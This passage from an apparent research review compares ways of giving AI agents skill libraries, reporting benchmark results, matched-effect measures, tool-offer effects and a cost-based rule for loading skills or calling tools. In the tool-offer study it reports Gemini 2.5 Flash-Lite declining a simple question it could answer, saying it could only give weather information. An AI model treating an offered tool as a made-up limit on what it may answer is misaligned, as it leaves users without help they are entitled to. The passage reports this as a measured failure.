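|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the library | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
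| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% |

Rewriting helped most where the retrieved skills were already relevant. A language model graded Claude's retrieved skills from 1 to 5 for relevance and coverage. They scored about 4.0 on Terminal-Bench and on SkillsBench with the curated skills included, but 3.5 on SkillsBench after the researchers removed the curated skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that rewriting multiplies the value of existing skills but doesn't create new knowledge.

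Claude's pass rate didn't improve when it made a practice attempt without the curated skills, which suggests that working on each job twice doesn't by itself explain the gain. Agents that wrote their own skills from scratch did worse still. In Li and colleagues' tests, three strong agents that did this scored 8 to 12 points below their pass rates with no skills, partly because writing the skills took effort away from the job.

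Rewriting each skill in advance, without knowing the task, takes less compute but raised Claude's pass rate by only about two percentage points on Terminal-Bench and on SkillsBench with the curated skills.

### Why the obvious comparison misleads

Comparing an agent's results on tasks where it retrieved a skill with its results on tasks where it didn't can't show whether retrieval helps, because the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty. If the agent tends to retrieve skills on easy tasks, retrieval can look helpful even when it makes the results worse.

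Here is an invented example with 100 tasks. The agent retrieves skills on 40 of them, which happen to be easy.

| | Retrieved a skill (40 tasks) | Retrieved nothing (60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the skill library switched off | 36 | 24 |
| Solved with the skill library switched on | 32 | 24 |

Retrieval can lower an agent's success rate even when the agent does better on tasks where it retrieves a skill than on tasks where it doesn't. Suppose an agent with a skill library retrieves a skill on 40 tasks and solves 80% of them, but solves only 40% of the other tasks. Retrieval appears to add 40 points. Without the library, however, the agent solves 90% of the same 40 tasks. This would happen if retrieval helped on two tasks, which the agent solves only with the library, and harmed six, which it solves only without it, for a net loss of four.

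*Skill Following* proposes a measure that makes this matched comparison. Let $n$ be the number of tasks on which the agent retrieved at least one skill, $b$ the number of those it solved only with the library on, and $c$ the number it solved only with the library off. The effect of retrieval is then

$$E=\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{2-6}{40}=-10\text{ points}$$

The paper calls this the Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect. From the definitions, the misleading gap $G$ equals

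$$G=D+E-E'$$

Here $D$ is the difference in accuracy between the two groups of tasks with the library off, and $E'$ is the effect of switching on the library for tasks where the agent retrieved nothing. In the example, $G=50-10-0=40$ points. The apparent benefit comes entirely from $D$, which reflects the difference in difficulty between the groups.

### Seventeen models on the matched measure

The researchers applied the measure to 17 models on short Python problems and on math problems. The models could search a library of nine coding skills or eight math skills, and each search put the full text of the three best matches into the prompt. Four models never retrieved a skill on the Python problems, which leaves 13 to compare there.

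Each of the 13 models worked through four sets of Python problems, giving 52 results. The matched effect was negative in 34, zero in six and positive in 12. In 17 results, the misleading gap and the matched effect had opposite signs. The worst result was Mistral Small's on one set of problems, where retrieval helped on one of 66 tasks and harmed 31, an effect of −45 points (95% confidence interval −58 to −33). The best was Qwen3-235B's, where retrieval helped on 13 of 71 tasks and harmed two, an effect of +15 points (6 to 25).

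On the math problems, retrieving a skill had a negative effect for 12 of the 17 models and no effect for four, and one model never retrieved a skill. Adding up the published counts, retrieval helped on 61 of 1,168 tasks and hurt on 199. Comparing a model's scores on problems where it retrieved a skill with its scores on the others can be very misleading. Llama-3.3-70B scored 14 points higher on the problems where it retrieved a skill, but its matched effect was −39 points.

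These numbers are a poor guide to how skills affect long, specialized tasks, because the problems were short, the skills covered standard techniques such as binary search, and the models were mostly small or old. The measure also includes all the effects of searching, even mistakes in the format of the agent's final answer. For two of the models with large losses, a language model checked the cases where retrieval seemed to do harm. In 64% of DeepSeek-V3.2's cases and 72% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, the final answer showed no clear sign that the model had used the skill.

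### Counting gains and losses

Even a matched comparison can mislead when each task runs only once, because chance decides the outcome of some borderline tasks. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* similarly notes that an individual failure can come from the model's limits, the checker or chance rather than from the skill.

*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skill libraries on 486 office tasks, using three model-harness combinations and three libraries for each. Across all nine comparisons, agents with skills solved 553 tasks they had failed without them and failed 324 they had solved without skills, a net gain of about five percentage points.

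Tank and Nama describe the 324 losses as a tax that cancels 59% of the gains. With one run per task, chance adds to both totals, so the net gain is more reliable than the size of the tax. After correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the 18 net effects were statistically significant, all for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on spreadsheet tasks, where skills added 11 to 12 points. The setup also favored skills, because the researchers had built the libraries from the agents' failures on the same tasks.

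### Relevant skills that add nothing

Guo and colleagues built SkillApt, a controller that uses earlier results to decide when to load a skill. In one study, they compared it with simpler policies on 111 tasks, using SRA-Bench's full library.

| Policy | Share of tasks with a skill loaded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never load a skill | 0% | 79.3% |
| Always load BM25's top result | 100% | 83.8% |
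| SkillApt | 31.5% | 83.8% |
| Always load the gold skill | 100% | 88.3% |

SkillApt matched the accuracy of always loading the top result with about 74% fewer tokens. But with only 111 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −6.3 to +6.3 points, so either policy could be several points better. The gap between never loading a skill and always loading the top result is only five tasks.

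Many loaded skills add nothing because the model can already solve the task without them. Guo and colleagues ran 240 of the controller's training tasks with and without the gold skill. The model solved 204 both ways, 23 only with the skill, seven only without it and six neither way. A log of successes with the skill loaded would contain 227 tasks, although the skill made the difference in at most 23 of them. When the researchers gave their controller only this kind of log, it loaded skills on 99.4% of new tasks.

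Even gold skills can make results worse. On another set of 80 medical tasks, the model solved 73 without the gold skills and only 63 with them, so a perfect retriever would have lowered the score. On 160 logic tasks in the same study, however, the gold skills raised the number solved from 124 to 140.

### Familiar tasks and missing facts

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the value of a skill's content from the effect of adding text to the prompt. The researchers built a library of 216,938 skills and tested it on small programming and data-processing tasks. For each task, they searched skill titles by keyword and put three of the skills they found in the prompt. As a placebo, they used three irrelevant skills of similar length.

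They then wrote tasks that depended on invented rules, such as a made-up checksum, which a model could learn only from one particular skill.

| Model | Familiar tasks, no skill | Familiar tasks, retrieved skills | Familiar tasks, placebo | Invented rules, no skill | Invented rules, right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 0% | 72% |
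| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 0% | 99% |

On familiar tasks, the retrieved skills did no better than the placebo. Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly worse with them than with no skills. But the comparison left out subject areas in which a model solved nothing on its own, where a skill might have helped most. The search also covered only titles, which is a weak method, so the result is little evidence about skills found by a better one.

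The results on invented rules show that models can learn something new from a skill and apply it. The 0% scores without the skill are by design, so the size of the improvement doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks.

A third test used real skills from the library. Each of its 18 tasks asked for details from a research paper, such as the dose of a reagent, and one skill in the library contained them. The models scored 0% without that skill and between 61% and 78% with it. They also scored 0% with keyword search, which returned general guides, such as a TensorFlow recipe, instead of that skill. Better retrieval would therefore have helped on these tasks.

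Sha and colleagues conclude that, in their tests, a skill helped only if the model lacked some knowledge, the library contained it and the search found it. This may be too strict as a general rule, because a model that knows every step of a job may still do better with a checklist. Jiang and colleagues classified how agents used skills and found that a skill steadied the agent's procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing facts in only 4.5%.

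### The effect of merely offering a tool

A tool can change a model's answers even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions in ten subject areas, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same subject that couldn't answer the question. For example, they asked for the indefinite integral of $x^2$ while offering a tool that computes only definite integrals.

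The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The last column shows the results when the researchers added a short instruction to the prompt, telling the model that tools are optional and don't limit what it may answer, and that it should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool offered | Called the tool | Correct, tool offered with the instruction |
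|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Llama often called the useless tool, which probably explains many of its errors. Flash-Lite rarely called it. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly answered that an anemometer measures wind speed, but when offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. That reply would pass BFCL's irrelevance test.

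The instruction restored most of the lost answers, so the models had evidently kept the knowledge. Flash-Lite's reply suggests it treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. The results for Grok and GPT-OSS show that the effect isn't universal. The study also didn't include the strongest current models.

The instruction made some models do worse on questions that required the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool 72.4% of the time instead of 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama and Flash-Lite improved so much on these questions that average accuracy across the six models rose from about 80% to 88%.

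Offering a skill search can have a similar effect. *Skill Following* varied what the search tool returned and compared accuracy on all the Python problems with accuracy when no search tool was available.

| What the search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| The normal skills | −15.8 points | −17.9 points |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.4 points | −17.9 points |
| Misleading skills | −9.6 points | −17.5 points |
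| Meaningless filler | −10.8 points | −7.1 points |
| Nothing | −10.0 points | −15.4 points |

Both models lost at least ten points when the search returned nothing, so much of the harm on these problems came from having or using the search tool rather than from the skills. The comparison between rows is rough because the tests of normal skills covered a wider range of problems.

Skill descriptions may also influence agents that never open the skills. Tank and Nama examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about financial documents correctly without skills but failed it with them. In 14, the agent hadn't opened a skill, but either the same failure occurred with several skill libraries or the agent's behavior matched something in a skill's description. This evidence is suggestive at best because they ran each case only once. The effect would also differ from skill shadowing,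 in which a longer list of skills leads agents to choose the wrong skill or none.

### When retrieval is worth its cost

Whether to give an agent a skill search depends on how often it will find something that helps. The average benefit per task is roughly

$$B=u\,g-w\,h-o-k$$

Here $u$ is the share of tasks on which the agent loads a helpful skill, and $g$ is how much that skill raises its chance of success. The share on which it loads an unhelpful skill is $w$, and $h$ is how much that skill lowers its chance of success. $o$ is the loss from merely offering the search, and $k$ is the amount of tokens and time used, expressed on the same scale.

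Suppose an agent searches a company library that covers the company's own accounting rules. If it loads a helpful skill on 30% of tasks and gains 50 points on each, $ug$ is 15 points. Loading unhelpful skills on 20% of tasks, with a loss of five points on each, subtracts one point overall, and offering the search subtracts another. The net gain is 13 points, which must be weighed against the tokens used. Now suppose the same agent searches a public library for help with routine programming. It gains 20 points on 5% of tasks, loses three points on 50%, and loses one point overall from being offered the search. The net result is −1.5 points before counting tokens. These numbers are invented, but the contrast fits the evidence from SkillCenter.

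The benefit also depends on the subject. In SkillsBench, curated skills added 28.8 points in the natural sciences but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, subjects that models have probably learned better in training. Stronger models will have learned more of what public skills contain, which should reduce the benefit of retrieving them, but someone will still have to supply a company's private rules. Even GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate in SkillsBench without skills, gained 16 to 20 points from curated ones.

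Rewriting skills for each job requires a full practice attempt, so it makes most sense for long or valuable jobs with relevant skills in the library. Collecting evidence on which skills help, as SkillApt does, is worthwhile only for skills that come up often. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, running 12 tasks with and without a skill took about 32,000 tokens, and selective loading saved about 635 tokens per task compared with always loading. At that rate, each skill has to come up about 50 more times before selective loading saves as many tokens as the test runs used.

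## Who should decide whether a retrieved skill is used

How much retrieval helps also depends on which part of the system decides whether to use a retrieved skill. The harness can insert the top result every time, make the model pick one skill before starting, or let it load skills as it works. The search tool can also make this decision by returning nothing when no skill fits.

On SRA-Bench, requiring the model to pick one skill worked better than inserting the top search result or letting the agent load skills freely. But most of that benchmark's tasks had a suitable skill on the list, which favors a rule that always loads something. Two newer systems allow a search to return nothing, though neither has published results for tasks that have no suitable skill. The right rule also depends on the harm a mistake would do, which is usually small for reading a skill but can be very large for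 a tool call.

### Three designs on SRA-Bench

Su and colleagues compared three designs on the same tasks. In the first, the harness pastes BM25's top result into the prompt. In the second, the model sees the names and descriptions of BM25's top 50 results and must name the most relevant skill, which the harness pastes in. In the third, the model sees the same 50 descriptions and may open skills as it works, or open none. The table shows average accuracy.

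| Model | No skill | Top result inserted | Must pick one | May load freely | Gold skill inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.8% | 32.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-70B | 47.8% | 52.7% | 59.2% | 48.5% | 64.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 43.4% | 48.5% | 56.6% | 46.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 45.5% | 53.3% | 43.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 54.3% | 62.4% | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3% | 56.2% | 62.8% | 59.9% | 67.5% |

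The forced choice did best for all six models. For Llama-70B it added 11.4 points, while free loading added only 0.7.

When models could decide whether to load a skill, those that loaded skills most often scored closest to their results under the forced choice. Llama-8B loaded a skill on 72% of tasks and scored almost the same under both designs. Llama-70B loaded one on 11% of tasks and gained almost nothing. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from skills the models never opened.

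The advantage over inserting BM25's top result instead comes from the models choosing better than BM25 does. The forced choice is nearly the same procedure as the reranking described earlier, and Qwen3-235B's scores with the two differ by only 0.2 points.

The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the loading decision. With free loading, Llama-70B got about 60 more medical tasks right than it did with no skill, but it opened a skill on only about ten of them. On TheoremQA, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 53.3%. The list of descriptions and the extra instructions probably changed its answers even when it loaded nothing, though chance may also have contributed.

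### Where a forced choice may lose

An agent that is forced to choose a skill from the retrieved list can't miss a suitable one by loading nothing, but it always loads an unsuitable one when the list contains nothing suitable. The value of forcing a choice therefore depends on how often the list contains a suitable skill.

Suppose the right skill adds 20 points to the chance of success and a wrong one subtracts three. When a suitable skill is on the list, the forced choice picks it 75% of the time. An agent that loads freely opens it 40% of the time and otherwise opens nothing. When no suitable skill is on the list, the free agent opens a wrong one 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they give the following average effects:

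| Tasks with a suitable skill on the list | Forced choice | Free loading |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +10.8 points | +6.3 points |
| 30% | +2.2 points | +2.2 points |
| 10% | −1.3 points | +0.5 points |

With these numbers, forced choice and free loading perform equally well when about 30% of tasks have a suitable skill on the list. On SRA-Bench, 84% did. The share could easily be below 30% for an agent that searches a public library for skills to handle unusual requests, and free loading would then do better. Below about 17%, forced choice would be worse than using no skills at all.

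Results on LogicBench, where BM25 often fails to find the gold skill, show some of this harm. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 75.0% with no skill to 70.0% with the forced choice. It was lower still, at 65.7%, with free loading, even though the model could have opened nothing. The option to load nothing helps only if a model can tell when to use it. The two larger Qwen models chose better and gained three to five points from the forced choice on the same questions.

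### Adding close distractors

Another design is to insert several skills and let the model pick the right one. Su and colleagues tested this by always including the gold skill and adding zero, two, four or eight distractors. They took the distractors alternately from the top of the BM25 and embedding results, skipping gold skills, and then shuffled the candidates. The distractors were therefore the skills a real search would be most likely to return by mistake.

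When the harness pasted the full text of every candidate skill into the prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the number of distractors grew. Accuracy held up better when the model saw only names and descriptions and chose which skills to open. With more distractors, letting the model choose often matched or beat pasting everything, even though pasting everything guaranteed that the correct skill's full text was in the prompt. Larger models were not consistently better at ignoring distractors.

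This is a good reason not to paste in the top five or ten results. The experiment didn't include the forced choice, so it doesn't show how well that design works with close distractors. It also had no condition with only distractors, where the best response would be to open nothing.

### Choosing a short list before the work starts

Preselection can also leave the final decision to the agent. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that cut the list to at most five skills before the agent began a SkillsBench job. The agent then saw only those skills' descriptions and could open any of them or none.

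The simplest method gives a language model the job and the full list of skills and asks it to name the useful ones. A second method takes the five closest matches from an embedding search. A third combines the two, starting with a language model that writes several short queries, each for a different capability the job is likely to need. For each query, an embedding search adds a fixed number of new candidates to a pool of up to about 100. The language model then picks up to five skills from the pool. Using separate queries keeps candidates for one part of a long job from filling the pool. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the pool contained every gold skill for 86.2% of jobs, compared with 78.0% when the search used the job description as a single query.

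The next table shows the share of jobs that agents solved at least once in three runs.

| Irrelevant skills added | Full list | Language model picks | Embedding search | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.3% | 52.4% | 48.0% | 53.7% |
| 100 | 49.4% | 54.9% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 38.6% | 51.6% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| 10,000 | not run | not run | 41.5% | 50.4% |

Preselection did not help with ten irrelevant skills, but it helped a lot with 1,000. In the larger case, GLM-5 solved 58.5% of jobs when a language model picked the skills, compared with 42.7% otherwise. The combined method was only slightly better than direct picking with 1,000, by about three results out of 246, but it still worked with 10,000.

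| With 1,000 irrelevant skills | Full list | Language model picks | Embedding search | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold skills the agent loaded | 27.4% | 62.0% | 58.6% | 67.1% |
| Gold skills filtered out | 0% | 29% | 27% | 22% |
| Tokens per run | 1.97 million | 547,000 | 503,000 | 554,000 |
| Median delay before starting | none | 19 seconds | not measured | 41 seconds |

Preselection by the language model removed 29% of the gold skills before the agent could see them, yet the agent loaded more than twice as many gold skills as it did from the full list. The loss was worthwhile because the agent had missed most of the gold skills when it chose from the full list. Preselection also cut token use by nearly three-quarters.

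A delay of 41 seconds matters little on these jobs, which took about 17 minutes on average, but it would be a nuisance in a chat. (The researchers timed the two methods in different periods, so the gap partly reflects how busy the servers were.) A more serious drawback is that the agent can't recover a skill that preselection removed, even if the job turns out to require it. Liu and colleagues suggest letting the system revise the short list during the job.

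The selection prompt instructs the model to return an empty list if no skill is relevant. But every library in the experiment included the job's gold skills, so an empty list was always a mistake. The results therefore don't show how often the model would return an empty list when no skill is relevant.

### How SkillBrowser returns nothing

In *SkillBrowser*, either the agent or the search tool can rule out using a skill. The agent can decide not to search, and the search tool can find that no skill qualifies.

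The agent starts without a list of skills. It has one general skill that explains how to search the library, and it works on the task as usual unless it decides that it needs help. To search, it fills in a structured request that describes the capability it needs and can also state required capabilities, input and output types, exclusions and other constraints.

The search tool, SkillGrep, then scores the candidates:

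$$S = 10\,e + 0.2\,w + 0.1\,v + 0.2\,f - m$$

Here $e$ is the similarity between embeddings, $w$ is the BM25 score, and $v$ measures word matches with separate parts of the skill, such as its usage conditions. A skill that ranks well in several of these searches gets a higher $f$. The penalty $m$ applies when the skill's text includes a warning against such a use, when the agent has excluded that kind of skill, or when the skill lacks something required.

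SkillGrep returns up to five of the candidate skills that score above a minimum. It returns nothing if none do, if every candidate conflicts with a required input or interaction constraint, or if every candidate lacks a required capability.

In the earlier example of a tax form in an obscure format, SkillGrep returns nothing if the agent states the format as a required input type and every form-filling skill accepts only PDFs. If the agent asks only for help filling in a tax form, the PDF skills can pass. Abstention therefore depends on the agent stating the right requirement and on the library's record of what each skill accepts.

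### What SkillBrowser's results test

*SkillBrowser* reports results for five models on SRA-Bench's six datasets. The full system did better in 23 of 30 comparisons with always inserting SkillGrep's results for the original question, and tied in one. Compared with the forced choice from BM25's 50 results, it did better in 21, tied in four and did worse in five. Its pooled accuracy was 75.9%, against 72.8% for the forced choice.

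A forced choice isn't always best, even when every task has a gold skill somewhere in the library, partly because agents can write better queries than the original question. On a sample of 100 ToolQA tasks, neither BM25 nor SkillGrep found a gold skill when searching with the original question. When agents wrote their own queries, 278 of 383 searches found one.

In other results, agents did worse when the decision was left to them. On ToolQA, every search by GLM-5.1 found a gold skill, but the model searched on only 34% of tasks. It solved 51% of the tasks, compared with 73% when the harness inserted the gold skill. GPT-5.4-mini searched on only about one LogicBench task in 20 and scored 71.7%, compared with 81.0% under the forced choice. For GLM-5.1, the only model with published timings, the full system also took longer than the forced choice on all six datasets.

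The paper also examines tasks that a model had solved both with no skill and with the gold skill. On these, SkillBrowser put skills into the prompt 70.9% of the time and reached 97.9% accuracy, while inserting the retrieved skills every time gave 93.2%. The gain is evidence against inserting skills automatically, but the selection of tasks exaggerates it. An agent that doesn't search nearly repeats the no-skill run, in which the model had already solved all of these tasks.

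None of this tests whether SkillGrep can recognize when no skill fits, because the library contained a gold skill for every task. One discouraging sign is that all 383 ToolQA searches returned five skills, including the 105 that found no gold skill. In a separate retrieval test, removing the mismatch penalty barely changed how well SkillGrep ranked gold skills, which isn't surprising because nearly all of the score comes from embedding similarity.

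### How Graph-of-Skills handles an empty search

*Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the rule for an empty search into the agent's instructions. The agent must search before starting, then read a status line in the reply. If the line shows no hit, the agent must acknowledge that it found no relevant skill and go on without claiming to have used one. If the line shows a hit, it should use the skills to narrow its options, open the files at the paths given, and adapt any scripts before writing new ones.

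A "no hit" status makes failed searches visible to users and developers, who could count them and add the missing skills. It doesn't help when the search reports an unsuitable skill as a hit. Liu, Li and colleagues list no minimum relevance score among their settings, so a "no hit" status may be rare. In six of the ten cases they describe in detail, the results included the same irrelevant skill, which automates a product called 21risk.

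The system's main purpose is to find skills that a job depends on but that its description doesn't mention. In a job about flood days, for example, a search for flood skills might miss the skill for downloading water levels. Graph-of-Skills links skills in advance, mainly when one produces something that another takes as input. A search starts from five good matches and spreads their scores along the links:

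$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{next}} = 0.2\,\mathbf{a} + 0.8\,T^{\top}\mathbf{s}$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ holds the starting scores, $\mathbf{s}$ the current scores, and $T$ the link strengths. Each round returns a fifth of the weight to the five starting skills and passes the rest to their neighbors. Links work in both directions, so a flood-detection skill can raise the score of the download skill that supplies its data. The system returns up to eight skills within a 12,000-character limit.

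Average reward on SkillsBench, with a library of 1,000 skills, was as follows:

| Model | Full library | Embedding search | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 19.3% | 31.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.2% | 10.4% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 27.4% | 21.5% | 34.4% |

With GPT-5.2 Codex, the system used 57% fewer tokens than showing the agent the full library. Removing the backward links lowered the reward from 34.4% to 25.3%, below the 29.3% that the system scored with no graph. When the library had only 200 skills, the system did no better than showing the agent all of them. Each result averages just two runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

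Embedding search did worse than the full library here but better in the preselection experiment with 1,000 irrelevant skills. Among other differences, one setup showed agents the descriptions of five skills, and the other gave them shortened text from up to eight.

Unlike the SRA-Bench experiments, this one included tasks with no gold skill in the library. For 11 of the 87 SkillsBench jobs, neither the 200-skill library nor the larger ones contained any of the skills written for those jobs. Liu, Li and colleagues left these 11 out of their main measure of recall, and the average rewards combine them with the other jobs. A useful next step would be to report how often the search returned nothing for these 11 jobs and what the agents did with any skills it did return.

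### A rule for when to load

Any of these designs has to weigh the chance that a skill fits against the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that it fits, $b$ the benefit if it does, $h$ the harm if it doesn't, and $c$ the cost in tokens and time either way. Using the skill is worthwhile when

$$p\,b-(1-p)\,h-c>0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{h+c}{b+h}$$

For a typical skill, the numbers might be close to those on SRA-Bench. The gold skill added about 14 points for Qwen3-235B, and Guo and colleagues measured a drop of about three points from non-gold skills. If we count the extra tokens and time as a one-point loss, the agent should load the skill whenever $p$, the probability that it will help, is above $4/17$, or about 24%. Loading a skill can therefore make sense even when it is more likely than not to be the wrong one.

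The same formula applies to tool calls. In the table below, completing one task is worth 100 points. The figures for tools are invented.

| Action | Benefit if it fits | Harm if it doesn't | Cost | Lowest chance worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a skill for a task the model often fails | 14 | 3 | 1 | 24% |
| Load a skill for a task the model nearly always solves | 2 | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| Call a read-only tool for live data | 80 | 3 | 1 | 5% |
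| Call a tool that transfers money | 100 | 5,000 | 1 | 98% |

Relevance affects the rule through $p$, and need affects it through $b$. The skill in the second row is as likely to fit as the one in the first, but the model has little to gain from it, so the agent should be nearly certain that it fits before loading it. If $b$ is smaller than $c$, the agent should not load the skill even if it is certain to fit.

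The last row shows why one threshold can't suit every action. If a developer sets it at 50% for everything, the agent ignores a skill with a 30% chance of fitting, even though loading it would gain 1.1 points on average. The agent also makes a transfer that has a 60% chance of being right, which loses 1,941 points on average, about the value of 19 completed tasks. Raising the threshold to 98% would make the transfers safe, but the agent would then load almost no skills.

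### Setting the threshold by action

Loading a skill and acting on it are separate steps, so they can have separate thresholds. An agent can open a skill that has a 30% chance of fitting the task, read it, and put it aside if it doesn't fit. Reading it also gives the agent a better estimate of $p$. If the skill includes a script that deletes files, the stricter threshold should apply to running the script.

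An irreversible tool call offers no such second look unless the harness adds one, usually by asking the user first. If users caught 99 of every 100 wrong transfers, the expected harm in the last row would fall from 5,000 points to 50. Even if the interruption raised the cost from one point to five, the agent could propose a transfer once it had a 37% chance of being right. But people who see many such requests may approve them without reading them, which would raise the threshold again.

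The model and the search tool can best estimate whether a skill or tool fits. The methods in earlier sections, such as steering with a probe, rebalancing attention and SkillApt's test runs, can improve decisions about relevance or need, but none of them measures how much harm a wrong transfer would do. The developer knows which tools can move money or delete records, and can set a stricter limit for each one in the harness, where a mistaken model can't override it.

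The rule also requires $p$ to be a probability, and a search score isn't one. A developer could estimate $p$ from past requests by checking how often a skill with a given score fit the task. The sample has to include requests for which the library had no suitable skill. Otherwise the estimates will be too high for the requests on which the agent shouldn't use any.
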